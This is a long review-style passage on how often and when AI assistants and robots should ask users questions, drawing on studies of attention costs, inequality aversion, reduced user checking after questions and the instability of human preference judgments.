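$$W = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i U_i^{\,1-\gamma}\Big]$$

Here $U_i$ is the utility of person $i$, and $\gamma$ is the aversion to inequality. At $\gamma = 0$, only total utility counts. At $\gamma = 2$, raising someone's utility from 1 to 2 counts 36 times as much as raising it from 8 to 9. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, only the worst outcomes matter.

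Some aversion to inequality is a reason to ask more questions. Suppose again that the groups are equal, with ten choices and $p = 0.1$. A single answer points to the wrong group 10% of the time, and those travellers end up with about 0.9 instead of 8.1. Three answers point to the wrong group only 2.8% of the time. Asking three questions lowers the average, but far fewer people get a terrible itinerary. The assistant can also hedge by mixing cheap and expensive guesses, which makes both very good and very bad itineraries less likely.

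With 25 choices and $p = 0.1$, the best number of questions rises and then falls:

| Aversion to inequality ($\gamma$) | Best number of questions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 2 |

At still higher values of $\gamma$, the best number of questions drops to zero. The worst possible utility in this model is 0, when every guess is wrong, and at extreme values of $\gamma$ only the probability of that outcome matters. For each set of answers the traveller could give, exactly one set of preferences makes all the remaining guesses wrong. Each extra question doubles the number of possible sets of answers, and so doubles the number of sets of preferences that lead to a utility of 0. The assistant can choose its guesses so that each of these sets of preferences is as rare as possible. With ten choices and $p = 0.1$, the probability of a utility of 0 is then about 6 in a million with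 no questions, 12 with one and 24 with two. Asking about everything would be worse still, since everyone would get a utility of 0.

The drop to zero happens only if a question costs at least as much as a correct choice is worth. If a question costs $c$, the worst possible utility after $k$ questions is $k(1-c)$. When $c$ is below 1, this rises with every question, so a designer who cares only about the worst outcome should ask about everything. The drop is therefore a poor guide for real assistants, whose questions may well cost less than 1. The initial rise has a more general cause, which is that extra answers make the assistant less likely to put someone in the wrong group.

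### A test on sushi

Park and colleagues tested their ideas on surveys by Toshihiro Kamishima in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi, cataloged in PrefLib's *Sushi Data (00014)* (2014). They counted each person's top two as liked and the other eight as not liked, and lowered the penalty for each question to 0.3. A decision tree chose the questions by information gain, and the program guessed the most likely answers to the rest. The program had to work out whether a person liked each of the ten kinds, which takes more questions than finding one kind they would enjoy.

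Asking one or two questions did not improve average utility over asking none, but asking three did, and asking four was best. Giving inequality more weight raised the best number to nine at $\gamma = 5$ and to all ten at $\gamma = 10$.

The last two results are hard to reconcile with the set-up. Everyone likes exactly two kinds, so nine answers always reveal the tenth. Nine questions therefore give everyone a utility of 7.3, while ten give everyone 7. An assistant that asked nothing and guessed that the person likes none of the ten would make two mistakes each time, giving everyone 8. Since everyone is better off this way than with ten questions, no aversion to inequality can justify asking all ten. The tree may have guessed badly, or the calculation may have differed from the published formula.

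The result for the average is more plausible. Four questions carry a total penalty of 1.2, so they beat this simple guess if they cut mistakes from two to fewer than 0.8. But the test is weak evidence that a fairer assistant should ask almost everything.

### Unequal costs, wrong answers and unknown populations

In the model, a question bothers everyone equally. With equal groups, ten choices and $p = 0.3$, one question helps anyone who would give up less than about 1.2 correct choices to avoid it and hurts everyone else. Because people differ in how much they mind questions, an assistant that asks everyone the same number will ask some too many and others too few.

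Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, let the number of questions vary between people, though for a different reason. They consider a developer who has an AI model predict many people's preferences and can afford to check only some of the predictions by asking. They prove that spending this budget to maximize average accuracy can leave one group very badly represented, even when the budget would have been enough to meet every group's minimum needs. Their method multiplies the expected improvement from a question by a factor that is larger for people whom the model currently represents badly:

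$$(U_i + \varepsilon)^{\rho - 1}$$

Here $U_i$ measures how accurately the data represent person $i$, and the designer sets $\rho$ and $\varepsilon$. With $\rho = -5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the values used in the fairness experiments, a question to someone with $U_i = 0.6$ counts about four times as much as an equally informative question to someone with $U_i = 0.9$. Language models were then trained on the resulting data in a test with synthetic people. Checking 20% of the predictions closed 75–86% of the average gap between training on AI predictions alone and training on correct answers alone.

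Park and colleagues also assume that people's answers are always right. If one answer in five is wrong, as for the traveller in the train example, asking about one of ten choices is worthwhile only if $p$ is below about 0.25, rather than 1/3. A wrong answer makes the assistant get that choice wrong and also draw the wrong conclusion about the others.

The assumption that the assistant knows the population may be the hardest to meet. A language model has to get this knowledge from its training data, and it can greatly underestimate how much people differ. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) had three families of models simulate real adults in Chile, France and Brazil who had chosen between pairs of policies. In the main comparisons, the simulated preferences varied only 0.4–10.5% as much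 as the real ones. On one set of Chilean choices, the models matched the real person's choice 53–61% of the time, while always picking the policy that was more popular among real participants matched it 68% of the time.

An assistant with such a narrow picture of people will ask too few questions. Suppose again that there are 30 choices, $p$ is 0.05 and 90% of travellers belong to the luxury group, so one question is worth asking. If the assistant believes that 97% do, it won't ask. Even if a traveller volunteers that they want the cheap hotel, the assistant will still think it 63% likely that they belong to the luxury group, and it will book the expensive option for everything else.

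## What questions cost the people who answer them

Park and colleagues' model subtracts the same amount for every question. But a shopper can answer "what size do you want?" in a moment, and may well resent a long message asking them to confirm something they have already said. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) quantified this difference in *Ask Less, Ask Better* and used it to test customer-service agents built on eight language models.

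### An attention cost for each question

Their attention cost for a conversation adds up a charge for every question $q$ the agent asks:

$$A = \sum_q \big[\,1 + e(q) + w(q)\,\big]$$

The charge for each question is $1 + e + w$ units, where 1 is for the interruption itself, $e$ is for reading effort and $w$ is for avoidability. A language model scores the question from 0 to 20 for how easy it is to read and from 0 to 10 for how much it was worth asking. On each scale, a perfect score adds nothing to the charge and a score of zero adds 1. A question scored 16 for readability and 8 for value therefore has a charge of 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 units, and the maximum charge is 3.

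A question scores high for value only if the task requires the answer, the user can supply it and hasn't already, and the agent can't look it up. Suppose two agents handling an exchange each ask one question. The first asks the customer to confirm their only order, which the agent could have looked up. The second proposes a replacement, which only the customer can approve. The first question takes more attention, though a simple count would treat the two alike. Identity checks and confirmations that company rules require don't count against the agent, because it has no choice about them.

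To check the formula, two annotators read 120 pairs of conversations and said which of each pair seemed more tiring. In the 60 pairs where both conversations had the same number of questions, they picked the one with the higher attention cost 75% of the time, excluding ties. Nearly all of this agreement came from the score for value, which alone matched their choices 74% of the time. Reading effort alone matched 57%, which is not clearly better than chance, but the paired conversations barely differed in reading effort, so it may still matter.

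This is modest support for the formula. Zhang and colleagues used only equal-count pairs whose costs differed by at least half a unit, which makes agreement easier. The annotators also read the questions without answering them, so their impressions are weak evidence about fatigue over a long series of questions.

### What a limit saves

The agents worked in retail, airline and telecom support, and in online shopping. A language model played the customer, who started with a vague request and gave details only when asked. Without a limit, the agents asked an average of 2.8 questions per conversation. The researchers then limited them to three questions, then two, one and none. Reward is the score for the completed task, out of 100.

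| Limit | Reward | Attention cost | Total reward kept | Gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 49.4 | 4.42 | 100% | 100% |
| Three questions | 46.6 | 2.84 | 94% | 80% |
| Two questions | 45.4 | 2.13 | 92% | 71% |
| One question | 42.3 | 1.19 | 86% | 49% |
| No questions | 35.4 | 0 | 72% | 0% |

Limiting agents to between one and three questions reduced the demand on attention by 36–73% and kept 86–94% of the reward. The second range overstates how well the limits work, because agents earned 35.4 points without asking anything. A limit of one question kept only about half of the reward that asking added.

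Whether a limit is worthwhile depends on how much people value their attention. Suppose someone would give up $\lambda$ points of reward to avoid one unit of attention cost. Two policies with rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ and costs $A_1$ and $A_2$ suit this person equally well at the break-even price

$$\lambda^* = \frac{R_1 - R_2}{A_1 - A_2}$$

Between no limit and a limit of three, this is (49.4 − 46.6) / (4.42 − 2.84), or about 1.8 points per unit. Anyone who puts a higher price on their attention should prefer the limit. Repeating the calculation for the other rows gives the best policy at each price:

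| Price of one unit of attention | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.8 points | No limit |
| 1.8 to 3.3 points | At most two questions |
| 3.3 to 5.8 points | At most one question |
| Above 5.8 points | No questions |

A limit of three is never clearly the best on these averages. An average question imposed a burden of about 1.6 units, and a point of reward is roughly one more successful task in a hundred. Someone willing to give up 1.8 points of reward to avoid each unit of burden would therefore accept about three more failures per hundred tasks to avoid one question per task. Zhang and colleagues did not measure what real customers would accept.

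The right limit on questions also depends on how well the agent asks, so one limit won't suit every model. GPT-6 Astra and Grok-4.6 gained 7 to 8 points per unit of attention, while the other models gained at most 3.3. On the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. With 3 points deducted for each unit of attention, the best limit was three questions for GPT-6 Astra, two for Grok-4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B, and one for the other five models.

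The effect of limiting questions also depends on the task. In online shopping, one question kept 93% of the gain from asking, because a shopper can list several requirements in a single reply. In the three support domains, it kept only 20–35%. In a separate test on research questions, where the user had two to 20 hidden clues, limits of one to eight questions reduced the demand on the user's attention by just 16% and lost 3.1 points.

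An agent could get around a limit by packing several questions into one message. Agents did this to some extent, as the share of messages with more than one question rose from 53% without a limit to 64% with a limit of one. But that limit still saved 68% when the researchers counted every question separately.

The savings look smaller from the customer's side because each conversation also included about 3.7 identity checks and required confirmations, which the limits did not affect. If each of these adds one unit to the attention cost, the limits save 17–38% instead of 36–73%. The limits would also save less with customers who volunteer more details. When the simulated customers followed the benchmarks' original instructions, GPT-6 Astra's attention cost without a limit was already 47% lower.

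### Why estimating the value of a question did not help

A hard limit of three questions blocks a fourth, however useful it might be. Zhang and colleagues tried two less strict methods. Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the attention their questions required by 16%. Adapting the value-of-information rule of Dong and colleagues did not reduce it.

In this adaptation, the agent lists up to five things the user might mean, assigns each a probability, and predicts how the user would reply to each of up to four questions. It asks the best question if the reply is expected to raise the probability of the likeliest interpretation by more than 0.27. Agents using this rule asked slightly more questions than agents without it, had a 4% higher attention cost, and earned 2.0 fewer points.

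This is partly because the gate was loose. It checked requests for clarification but let confirmations and suggestions through. In the support domains, a question that still failed after two revisions went to the customer anyway. The models also gave high estimates of the gain from their own questions. In a sample from three GPT models, the typical estimate was 0.45, and 82% of the estimates were above the threshold.

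A stricter gate did not solve the problem. When the researchers enforced every rejection and raised the threshold to 0.50, the three GPT models asked about half as many questions, but they earned 4.2 points less than agents that had a simple limit and took up as much of users' attention. In another test, agents with both the gate and a simple limit asked as many questions as agents with the limit alone, but earned 4.6 points less while taking up the same amount of attention. The questions that passed the gate were therefore worse than those the agents chose without it. Among the questions that passed, the estimated gain had no correlation with the judge's score for value.

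The gate also wrongly considered only the rise in probability, whereas Dong and colleagues' original rule also considered how much was at stake. Zhang and colleagues took the gate's threshold from a set of attention prices, which are in different units from the rise in probability.

Dong and colleagues also used the original rule on an easier problem. In their guessing games, the agent chose from a known list of 100 animals or 15 diseases, and its questions had a fixed set of possible answers. A customer-service agent has to come up with its own list of things a customer might mean, and a precise calculation is of little use if that list is poor. Zhang and colleagues stress that their result applies to their own adaptation, not the original method.

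### Remembering what the user has said

Many avoidable questions ask for something the user has already said. Zhang and colleagues address this by reviewing each question before the agent sends it. A second call to the same language model can approve the question, replace it with a better one or block it. This call can use a memory that contains the user's exact words, a running summary of the task, and links from the summary to its evidence. The memory keeps the user's words separate from facts the agent has looked up, because finding a larger size in stock does not mean the customer wants it.

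With the same limit on questions, this review lowered the attention cost by a further 13% and the reward by 0.8 points. The agents saved attention mostly by asking fewer questions, and most of those they dropped were poor. They asked 20% fewer questions that the judge scored 4 or below, but only 5% fewer that it scored 8 or above. The review made no detectable difference to reward compared with a plain limit at the same attention cost. It added about eight seconds of computing per conversation.

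Without the memory, the reviewer blocked good and bad questions about equally, and agents earned 0.7 points less than they would have with a plain limit that took the same amount of attention. The effect of the memory was clearest in the telecom tasks. With GPT-6 Astra, the rate of repeated questions about the customer's phone line was 36% when the reviewer had no memory, 18% when it could see more of the recent conversation, and 1% when it had the full memory.

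In online shopping, the review did harm. If a product page listed the available waist sizes, the reviewer often treated the shopper's size as known and blocked the question about it. Almost 95% of the blocked questions were about requirements the shopper had not yet revealed. Zhang and colleagues then required the reviewer to give evidence for each block, such as an earlier reply from the shopper. This raised the reward from 40.0 to 45.2 points for three GPT models. The same change seemed to hurt results in early tests on retail support, so they used it only for shopping.

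The attention cost counts only the questions an agent asks, so an agent that asks one excellent question and then buys the wrong product has a very low attention cost. In the shopping tasks, each shopper had about seven hidden requirements. Even agents with no limit learned only 31% of them, and agents with a limit and the memory-based review learned 23%.

### People check less after answering questions

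The attention cost also excludes anything that happens after the user answers. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 180 participants on what people do next. Each participant used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. The assistant asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences before making a recommendation, and gave the other half a recommendation immediately.

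Each recommendation had three paragraphs, and each paragraph had to meet one fixed requirement. Each participant received three recommendations, one correct and two that each broke one requirement. For example, a new smart lock had to be in place within a week. The assistant asked whether the participant wanted to install it themselves or have someone else do it. The faulty recommendation followed the answer but chose a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could spot the error by comparing the recommendation with the list of requirements, which stayed on the screen.

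| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Felt need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

The differences are small to moderate, at 0.54 standard deviations for reading time, 0.38 for how often people accepted a recommendation, and about 0.3 for satisfaction. After answering questions, people accepted 13 percentage points more of the faulty recommendations and 15 points more of the correct ones. They still preferred correct recommendations by about the same margin, so the questions seem to have made them more accepting in general.

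People who had answered questions were also more likely to accept a recommendation with an error if the error was in a part that the questions had touched. They accepted 60% of these recommendations and pointed out the error in 23% of cases. When the error was elsewhere, they accepted 43% and pointed it out in 37% of cases. The 43% is close to the 39% for people who had answered no questions, so most of the extra acceptance of errors came from the parts that the assistant had asked about.

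Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes that part of the decision feel settled. Someone who has just discussed how to install a lock may see no reason to check when it will arrive. But the paragraphs on topics covered by the questions also matched the participant's own preferences, while the others matched a randomly chosen preference. People may have read a paragraph less critically because it suited them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Familiarity with the topic could also explain some of the faster reading.

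People who answered questions may also have noticed fewer errors, but this is less certain. When Zheng and colleagues later pointed out the errors, these people said they had noticed 40% of them, compared with 50% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Some people also kept a paragraph that they said they had recognized as faulty. The decisions were hypothetical, so people might check more carefully before signing a real lease.

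People accepted 39% of faulty recommendations without questions and 52% with them. If that result holds outside the experiment, questions would have to make faulty recommendations a quarter less common (0.39 / 0.52 = 0.75) to keep the number of accepted errors the same. Questions about preferences may not do that for errors of this kind, since the one-week deadline was already clear. Fewer checks also mean fewer corrections, which is a problem for methods like REVOIR that rely on users to object to wrong answers.

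### Why satisfaction is a poor measure

The two groups in Zheng and colleagues' experiment received the same number of faulty recommendations, yet the people who had answered questions were more satisfied. They had some reason to be, because their recommendations fitted their preferences better. Requests to change something as a matter of taste fell from 19% to 11% of recommendations. But people rated their satisfaction before they learned about the errors, so their ratings could hardly reflect mistakes they had missed.

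A developer who compared only satisfaction ratings would conclude that the questions had helped, and would miss that people had also accepted more plans that would fail. Asking about trust would not have revealed the problem either, since trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the groups. A better test is whether the plan people end up with meets all their requirements, including the ones they forgot to check.

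Zheng and colleagues propose that assistants run extra checks on the parts of a response they asked the user about, because people are likely to examine those parts least. An assistant could also ask the user to compare the finished plan with the requirements, although that would demand more of the user's attention. The researchers tested neither idea.

### Robots that ask constantly, occasionally or by invitation

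Questions can also make people check more. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) had 24 people teach a humanoid robot named Simon simple concepts such as "house", a pink triangle on top of a square. People laid out paper shapes and told Simon whether they formed a house. Simon could ask them to swap one shape for another, but they could ignore the request.

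Each person taught four versions of Simon. One never asked questions, and one asked after every example. Another asked only when the person had just given a useless example or when few useful ones were left. The last asked only when the person said, "Do you have any questions?"

Only six of the 24 people managed to teach the exact concept to the silent version. All three versions that asked questions learned significantly better, with no significant difference between them. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because everyone taught the silent version first.

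People overestimated how much the silent robot had learned, which could lead them to stop too early. When the robot asked questions, they underestimated how much it had learned and kept teaching after it knew the concept, so the sessions were no shorter. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, however, questions made people check less. Timing may explain the difference. The robot, Simon, asked while it was still learning, so each question showed that it didn't yet know something. The assistant in Zheng and colleagues' experiment asked first and then presented a finished plan, which could suggest that there was nothing left to decide.

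People disagreed about how often Simon should ask questions. Some found constant questions easiest because they didn't have to think of examples, while others felt bombarded or sidelined. When choosing between a version that asked occasionally and one that waited to be invited, two thirds chose the one that waited, mostly because it left them in control. The rest preferred occasional questions, which took less effort and felt more balanced. But waiting for an invitation works only if people remember to give one, and some forgot.

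People answered a larger share of questions from the version of the robot that asked constantly, though Cakmak and colleagues had expected them to answer more readily when it asked less often. One reason may be that the other two versions asked more useless questions. The robot could request only one new shape at a time, so some requests were just steps toward an informative example. Most of the questions people declined in the occasional version were of this kind. People who had led the lesson from the start may also not have wanted to give up control halfway through.

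The best moment to ask also depends on what else the person is doing. *EgoAsk* (2026), a study of household robots, distinguishes three burdens on the person teaching the robot: working out what it still doesn't know, remembering a task's details afterward, and coping with interruptions. The researchers expect the robot's questions to ease the first burden. Asking during the task may leave the person less to remember later but interrupt them more.

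The kind of question matters as much as the timing. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012), 18 people taught a robot named Simon tasks such as pouring cereal, and the researchers timed the robot's questions and the people's answers.

| What Simon asked for | Time to ask | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|
| A yes or no to a motion it performed | 14.1 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
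| A new demonstration from a given starting point | 7.4 seconds | 24.1 seconds |
| Whether a feature matters, such as the angle of the bottle | 9.6 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

Thirteen of the 18 people thought the questions about features were the smartest. People also ask this kind of question themselves, and when 12 other people learned similar tasks from videos, 82% of their questions were about features. But a few participants didn't understand Simon's feature questions at first, and without them the average answer took about four seconds.

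A question about a feature took about 17 seconds to ask and answer. A yes-or-no question about a whole motion took just as long, because Simon had to perform the motion first. A request for a demonstration took 31 seconds. Answering time alone is a better measure of the person's effort, and a demonstration took seven times as long to give as a yes or no. INQUIRE assumed a ratio of only four in its illustrative effort scores.

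## Whether people give the same answer twice

In the train example, the traveller wanted the cheap train but said "fast" by mistake. People can also answer the same question differently on different days without misspeaking either time. Researchers can measure how often this happens by repeating questions, but surveys that collect preferences for AI systems usually ask each question only once.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people some of the same questions repeatedly over two weeks. Participants read about two fictional patients who needed a kidney transplant and chose which should get the only available kidney. They made 60 such choices in each of up to ten sessions. Six of the 60 pairs appeared in every session. The researchers varied which patient appeared on the left and the order of the details to make repeated pairs harder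 to recognize. They designed three of the six pairs to be easy and three to divide people.

They ran the study twice. The first version described patients by four features, including child dependents and past serious crimes, and the analysis covered 19 people. The second used five features, including years on the waiting list and obesity, and covered 52 people. A person's stability on a pair is the share of their answers that match the one they gave most often, so it can't fall below 50%.

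People gave their usual answer about 99% of the time on the easy pairs and 86–90% of the time on the four pairs that actually divided participants. Two answers from the same person differ more often than these figures suggest, because either answer can be the unusual one. Someone who departs from their usual choice 10% of the time gives two different answers 18% of the time. Judging from the published averages and spread, two answers from the same person to a divisive pair in the second version would differ about one time in five.

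Some people split their answers to a divisive pair almost evenly between the two options, while others always gave the same answer. Only five of the 52 people never changed their answer to any of the six repeated pairs.

### Which answers changed

Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. In the second version, people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. For one pair, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average instead of 9.1. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the changes either. One of the easy pairs differed in all five features, as the divisive pairs did, and people were still 99% stable on it.

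The clearest pattern was that people changed their answers more often when they valued the two patients about equally. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate how much weight they gave each feature, then added up the weights to score each patient's priority. On the divisive pairs, the further apart the two scores were, the more consistently the person answered (a correlation of 0.43). Part of this correlation is probably automatic, because the repeated answers were included in the estimate, and someone who keeps switching will appear to value the two patients equally.

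*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, avoided that problem by estimating the weights only from pairs that were not repeated, and found the same pattern. It analyzed 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answers to repeated pairs 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. People who took more features into account were less stable.

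Both studies also looked at whether people changed how they decide. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session's choices and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs on average, compared with 73–75% for models of two different people. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that one person's decisions in different sessions are only slightly more alike than different people's decisions.

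People do seem to change how they weigh the features, but by less than that comparison implies. Sixty answers are too few to fit a model precisely, and even a simulated person who followed fixed rules without error agreed with themselves on only 88–89% of pairs. The models of different people also drew on all of each person's sessions, which should make them less noisy than models of a single session.

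In the follow-up, the researchers split participants at the median on how often their answers changed and on how much the models fitted to their sessions changed. The 153 people who were unstable on both measures were the hardest to predict. A neural network trained on one person's answers mispredicted that person's other answers 16 percentage points more often in this group than among the 147 people who were stable on both. Predictions for the unstable group also tended to get worse as more time passed after training.

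### When the next question depends on earlier answers

Active elicitation uses each answer both to estimate what the person wants and to pick the next question. Suppose an assistant is estimating how much a traveller would pay to save an hour, somewhere between $0 and $80. The traveller refuses to pay $40 or $20 but would pay $10, so the assistant searches between $10 and $20. Then the traveller starts a better-paid job and would now pay $50. Every remaining question falls between $10 and $20, the traveller says yes each time, and the assistant settles on $20. A price chosen at random from the full range would have had a three-in-eight chance of falling between $20 and $50, where a yes would contradict the earlier refusals and reveal the change.

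This assistant treats every answer as correct and permanent. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested two less rigid methods on simulated people. One picked the pair whose answer was hardest to predict from a simple model of earlier answers. The other picked the pair with the highest expected information gain. They compared both methods with asking up to 50 random questions, in cases where three common assumptions fail.

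The first assumption is that preferences stay the same. Partway through the session, some simulated people started using only one feature, some started using more features, and some switched to unrelated weights. With five features, the information-gain method usually recovered. For example, when people kept only their most important feature after ten questions, it overtook random questions within about ten more. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods often did no better than random questions for the rest of the session, and sometimes did worse.

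The second assumption is that the program has the right kind of model. The program modeled people as adding up weighted features, but some simulated people followed if-then rules, such as giving priority to anyone over 50 whatever their exact age. Others gave dependents more weight if the patient was young, or used a feature that was missing from the program's model. Active questioning still helped when the mismatch was small. When it was large, active questioning did about as well as asking random questions, because the program was using a wrong model of the person to predict which questions would be informative.

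The third assumption is that answers contain little noise, and the kind of noise mattered more than the amount. In one version, people valued both patients consistently but made a random error when comparing them. The information-gain method beat random questions even with a lot of this noise. In the other version, the weights varied from question to question, and active questioning gave almost no advantage. A likely reason is that an error of fixed size matters less when the two patients are very different, so a program can look for pairs that people will answer reliably. When the weights vary, the error grows with the differences between the patients.

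Answers to close calls change more often under both kinds of noise, so we can't tell from the pattern Boerstler and colleagues found which kind people have. The 2025 follow-up suggests that people differ. Fifty-five participants often changed their answers even though the models fitted to their sessions stayed fairly similar, which looks like errors in comparing. For another 153, both the answers and the models were unstable, which looks more like varying weights.

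Program designers can compensate, for instance by giving recent answers more weight or by letting features interact. But each remedy requires knowing which assumption has failed, and discounting old answers wastes good evidence if the person has only made slips. These simulations had no real participants, so they show how active questioning can fail but not how often it does.

### Slips and errors that persist

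Repeating a question is the obvious remedy for unreliable answers, and how well it works depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose each answer is wrong 20% of the time and a wrong answer today says nothing about tomorrow's. The majority of three answers is wrong if two or all three are wrong:

$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

Suppose instead that 20% of travellers misread "flexible ticket" as "refundable ticket" every time. Their majority answer is still wrong, whether they are asked three times or a hundred. In the middle row of the table below, 10% of travellers always misread the question and the rest make independent mistakes 11% of the time.

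| Kind of error | One answer is wrong | Two answers differ | Majority of three is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 20% | 32% | 10.4% |
| Half persistent | 20% | 18% | 13.1% |
| All persistent | 20% | 0% | 20% |

The error rate for a single answer is the same in every row, but answers look most consistent in the rows where repeating the question helps least. Repeating a question can detect only the part of the error that is independent from one answer to the next. The kidney studies therefore measure how much people's answers vary, but not how often people give the same wrong answer each time.

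In the train example, where a right booking is worth 10, repeating the question would raise the expected worth from 8.0 to 8.96 if the errors were independent. The assistant can ask a second time, and a third time only if the first two answers differ, which takes 1.32 extra questions on average. Repeating is then worthwhile if each extra question subtracts less than about 0.7 from that worth. But someone who hears the same question twice in a minute will probably repeat their first answer, right or wrong, so the errors would hardly be independent.

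Pooling answers from many people works in a similar way. In one of the divisive pairs, 52.9% of all answers favored patient A, and Boerstler and colleagues argue that individual instability of about 14% makes it hard to be sure of that majority. But if everyone wavers equally and independently, wavering pulls the result toward 50% without reversing it, and about 54% of people would usually favor A. The small number of participants seems a bigger reason to doubt the majority.

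People can be very consistent and still mean different things by their answers. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale, then later rated some pairs again with the order reversed. No second rating differed from the first by more than one point. Agreement between annotators on overall similarity was much lower, at 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of one annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another who takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". Asking either of them again would not reveal that they understand the word differently.

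An assistant like Alice's flight assistant could reveal some persistent errors by repeating a question with the options swapped, such as a habit of picking the option on the left. In one Danish travel survey, people chose the left-hand option so often in their first question that the researchers found no significant effect of travel time on those choices.

### Fatigue or practice

In *Not bored yet*, Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012) reanalyzed the Danish survey and four others to find out whether people's answers get worse during a long questionnaire. A widely cited 1994 paper that Daly co-wrote had found that they do. In *Learning and fatigue during choice experiments*, Savage and Waldman (2008) asked people to choose repeatedly between high-speed internet services. People who answered by mail stayed consistent throughout, but the quality of online answers declined.

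Researchers tell fatigue from learning by letting the rationality coefficient, $\alpha_t$, vary with the question's position $t$, with $\alpha_1$ set to 1. If $\alpha_t$ falls as the survey goes on, answers are becoming more random, which suggests fatigue or boredom. If it rises, people seem to be getting better at the task. This works only if each person gets the questions in a different random order. Otherwise, a run of hard questions at the end would look like fatigue.

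All five surveys in the reanalysis asked each person eight to 16 questions in random order. Hess and colleagues found no general decline. In one group of drivers in Atlanta, $\alpha_t$ rose to 1.23 by the eighth question. At that level, someone who picked the better of two options 80% of the time at the start would pick it 85% of the time at the end. Elsewhere, $\alpha_t$ mostly moved up and down without a trend. Allowing for these changes made almost no difference to the researchers' conclusions about people's preferences.

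This is good evidence that 16 questions are not too many in a well-designed survey. It doesn't refute the result from Savage and Waldman, because three of the five surveys were personal interviews, where an interviewer is there to keep the respondent's attention. However, respondents to one of the others, a fully online survey with 15 questions, showed no clear fatigue either.

The coefficient can rise without the answers getting better, because someone who gets tired and starts picking whatever is cheapest becomes perfectly predictable. In the 2025 kidney follow-up, the people with the most stable answers relied more and more on their most important feature as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that these people may have been saving effort, or may have worked out what mattered to them. The choices look the same in both cases, so a researcher would have to ask people why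 they made them.

People who label data for AI often answer far more than 16 questions, and there is less evidence about them. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) covers three people who labeled texts by sentiment in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 during training to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches, which could mean that the labelers had stopped thinking about each text. Agreement between them also fell most steeply in the later batches. But the trend toward longer runs was clear for only two of the three labelers, and three is a very small sample.

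An older and larger analysis, *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016), found no significant fatigue among long-term workers on crowdsourcing sites. Their accuracy fell by only 1.5% on average over their whole time working. Tired workers may have taken a break or quit, so the result may not apply to annotators who have to finish a fixed quota. The kidney studies probably also lost their most easily bored participants, since only 29 of the 82 people who joined the second version completed all 600 choices.

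Close calls also occur in AI training data. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of AI responses again after three days. They were much less likely to prefer the same response again if they had first called it "slightly better" than if they had called it "much better". The researchers therefore tested models only on the "much better" judgments. This makes the test less noisy, but it leaves out the cases where predicting people's choices depends most on how they weigh one quality against another.

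### Preferences that people form while answering

An answer can be an "error" only if there was a right answer to give. Many psychologists doubt that there is one for unfamiliar questions. They think people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate" describe the same treatment but lead people to choose differently.

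Ghafouri and colleagues apply this view to the human judgments used to train language models, and distinguish two cases that a noisy-choice model treats alike. Someone who rates an AI's neutral reply to a political question differently on different days may be weighing real considerations that pull in opposite directions. Someone who gives wildly different ratings to a routine greeting probably has no view about it, and answered only because the form required it. Only the first person's ratings carry any information about their values.

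Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly people hold such judgments. Fifty people chose the better of two AI responses and then explained their choice. In a fifth of the trials, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. People noticed only 9% of these swaps. One participant picked an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet.

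Wu takes this as evidence that context shapes the preferences themselves. The result may partly reflect poor memory, because participants saw the swapped response alone and had read both texts only once. Some participants who didn't notice a swap still gave explanations that described the response they had originally chosen. The experiment shows that people will defend a choice they didn't make, though not that their original choice was arbitrary. This is a good reason not to treat an explanation as confirmation of an answer.

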